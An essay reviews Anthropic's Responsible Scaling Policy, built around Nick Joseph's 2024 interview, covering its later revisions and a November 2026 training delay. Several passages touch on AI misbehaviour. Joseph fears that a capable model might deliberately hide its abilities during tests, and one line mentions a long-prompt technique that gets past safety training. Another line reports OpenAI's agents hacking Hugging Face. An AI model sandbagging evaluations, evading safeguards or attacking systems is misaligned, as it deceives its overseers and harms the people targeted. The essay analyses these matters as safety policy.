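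To check whether Claude 3 could help with biological weapons, Anthropic gave it multiple-choice questions and compared how well people did relevant tasks using Claude and using a search engine. Anthropic also tested for early signs that a model could spread by itself, with tasks such as planting a security hole in a popular open-source program and writing a worm that infects undefended machines. The testers used a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since anyone who stole the model could remove that training.

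Anthropic planned to repeat the tests each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure includes improvements in algorithms as well as increases in computation, so if a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, each unit of compute used with it counts double. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the yellow and red lines. A model just below the yellow line could therefore grow fourfold before the next tests, leaving it a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) short of the red line.

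Wiblin reported that Zvi Mowshowitz thought this margin too small, because abilities can jump suddenly and testers can miss them. Joseph said the size of the margin was a judgement call and admitted that nobody really knew how much effective compute separated the two lines.

Claude 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Joseph did not run the tests, but his team's plans all depended on the results. The tests had to happen partway through training, and he helped coordinate them so that his team would not have to halt the run just because they were not ready. Part of him found the exercise "kind of silly", since Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, which had caused no catastrophe. But he valued it as practice while mistakes still had minor consequences.

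### His arguments and the objections

Joseph liked the policy partly because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on it. Someone who expects models to have catastrophic abilities next year can accept that a developer must take certain precautions if its model shows a certain ability. So can someone who expects such abilities never to appear, since they don't think the precautions will ever be required.

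He also thought the policy made safety work commercially important. If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic could not earn money from it until the safeguards worked, however much effort had gone into them. He said that someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on when a model reached that level of capability.

Wiblin objected that the policy was full of vague words. For instance, it required Anthropic to make theft by certain attackers "unlikely" without defining how unlikely. Joseph accepted this and wanted to make the policy more concrete, but he feared that a precise rule might prove wrong and that correcting it would damage credibility. In the meantime, the policy relied on staff interpreting it in good faith.

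Wiblin wanted outsiders to judge AI models, just as large companies need outside auditors for their accounts. Joseph said he would also be more comfortable with that, but no established auditors had the necessary expertise and everyone's trust.

The most common complaint Wiblin had received was that Anthropic could simply drop the policy. Joseph replied that the board had formally adopted it, so anyone who wanted to ignore it would have to persuade the board, the leadership and the staff. He said he would refuse to train a model in breach of the policy, and that if he agreed, his team would refuse. His answer addresses secret breaches better than open revisions, because employees have less reason to refuse once the board has changed the policy.

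The policy also had a clause that might let Anthropic proceed if less careful competitors were far ahead. Joseph described it as a last resort and denied that the company planned to use it as a loophole.

Wiblin pressed Joseph longest on promises that nobody knew how to keep. Anthropic expected the policy's later levels to require protection against hackers working for the most capable governments, and no such protection existed. Wiblin thought the company would eventually have to choose between stopping for years and weakening the policy, and that the pressure to weaken it would be strong. Joseph said Anthropic should pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and, if that failed, warn governments and other companies. He was more optimistic than Wiblin that those governments and companies would act once the danger was clear. If they did not, he accepted that Anthropic might fail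 as a business.

Joseph worried most that testers would fail to draw out everything a model could do. A failed attempt to get a model to do something proves little, because a better researcher might succeed, and a capable model might deliberately hide its abilities. He also worried about risks that nobody had foreseen or that would arrive earlier than expected.

Joseph did not want a pause in 2024, because he thought AI products were clearly useful, catastrophic risks were not yet obvious, and only the most careful companies would stop. He thought the time for a pause might come, but he wanted it to be justified by tests showing catastrophic abilities and evidence that safeguards had failed. He also said the RSP was no substitute for regulation, since only governments could deal with companies that had no such policy. He hoped lawmakers would learn from the voluntary policies what to require.

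### Should people worried about AI help to build it?

Mowshowitz had raised a more basic objection that applied to Joseph's own job. On the same podcast earlier in 2024, he argued that people should not take jobs that make the most powerful models more capable, because faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems.

Joseph replied that safety research often needs advanced models. Anthropic's safety researchers had found that users could get round a model's safety training by filling a very long prompt with examples, which they could only discover with a model able to read such prompts. But needing strong models doesn't necessarily justify building stronger ones, and Wiblin pointed out that researchers still had plenty to learn from Claude 2 and Claude 3. Joseph thought safety research would be better targeted as AI approached human-level generality, and that the last year before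 then would be the most useful. He may be right, but capabilities work also makes that year come sooner.

He also guessed that if Anthropic vanished, its competitors would not slow down. But he hoped they would follow Anthropic's example on safety, and if they pay enough attention to copy its precautions, they probably respond to its speed as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race, when it could set an example from second place.

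Competitors do sometimes slow down. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But because a security breach caused the pause, it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if Anthropic disappeared. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is closer to Joseph's view. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI research.

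Joseph also took one episode at Anthropic as evidence that the safety staff, like him, thought it critical to stay at the frontier. Before the company released Claude 3 Opus, several problems came up at once, and his team had nobody free for one critical research project. At a company retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team went upstairs and worked on the project for the next two weeks. This helped convince Joseph that he was "maybe not doing evil".

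The episode is good evidence of what those colleagues believed, but people who oppose Anthropic's strategy are less likely to work there, and some who do work there leave. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. The rescue took most of a safety team away from its usual work for two weeks.

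Mowshowitz's case has weaknesses too. Extra time helps only if people use it well, and one person who turns down a job adds very little time if the company hires someone else. If careful people avoid these jobs, less careful people will make more of the decisions.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October 2026 and called on safety-minded staff in general to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls once playing down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. Joseph could be making the same mistake, though Bengio's experience does not show that he is. Following Bengio's advice also has a drawback, because Joseph was relying on employees to refuse to break the safety policy, and they can only do that if they stay.

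### The policy after 2024

Joseph was describing the first version of the RSP. Anthropic (2026) lists seven later ones on a page last updated on 26 May 2026.

| Version | Effective from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexibility, and six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research |
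| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the general commitment to stop training |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's independent trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

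Joseph's worry about testing proved justified within months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts. It also had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, a year after the interview. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its February 2026 post on version 3.0 that the policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. This supports Joseph's argument about incentives, although it is the company's own assessment.

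His argument that an if-then rule could unite people held up less well, because such a rule works only if they can tell when a model has met the condition. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and the company had more powerful models by the time such studies finished.

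Version 3.0 then removed the commitment to pause training. As quoted by PC Gamer, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic explained that the thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that it might not be able to meet the requirements of later levels on its own. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

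The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders must review in some circumstances. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors. The policy no longer has a general rule that would require Anthropic to stop training, though since version 3.1 the text has stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

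Wiblin had predicted something close to this. Joseph had said that Anthropic should pause if it could not keep its promises, but the company loosened them before reaching that point. Joseph also promised to refuse to train a model in breach of the policy, though there is no report of anyone asking him to do so. That promise now protects against less than it did in 2024, because he based it on commitments that Anthropic has since loosened.

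He also said people should lose trust in Anthropic if it changed the policy in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks". Opinion on version 3.0 was divided. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, the old policy always allowed revisions, and the new one gives the public more information. But the new policy also makes it easier for Anthropic to keep training without adequate safeguards, which adds risk. By a reasonable reading of Joseph's standard, people should trust the company's written commitments less than they did in 2024.

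Anthropic has moved in the direction he wanted on auditing. Besides the outside reviews, it has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic removed the rule, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model, Joseph's part of the work, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished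 models) to alignment and related work.

Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with capabilities. He still opposed a complete stop, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

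The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which Lifland thought slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Other research continues while the pretraining run waits.

The group was more impressed by another measure that Amodei announced, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If companies kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain and measure only delay, and better security could be worth having even if it didn't delay dangerous capabilities.

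Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much the delay set Anthropic back. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Another considered moving so many researchers to safety work a real sacrifice.

The Financial Times had reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary. Amodei, however, presented the delay as voluntary. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. The same criticism applies to the November delay,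 which Anthropic could also end voluntarily.

None of these accounts of the delay or the rewrite includes a comment from Joseph. The delay partly resembles what he recommended in 2024, since Anthropic put extra effort into safety and security while it waited, and Amodei urged the rest of the industry to slow down too. But Joseph had wanted a pause to be based on tests showing catastrophic abilities and on safeguards that had failed, and Amodei did not offer such evidence for this delay.
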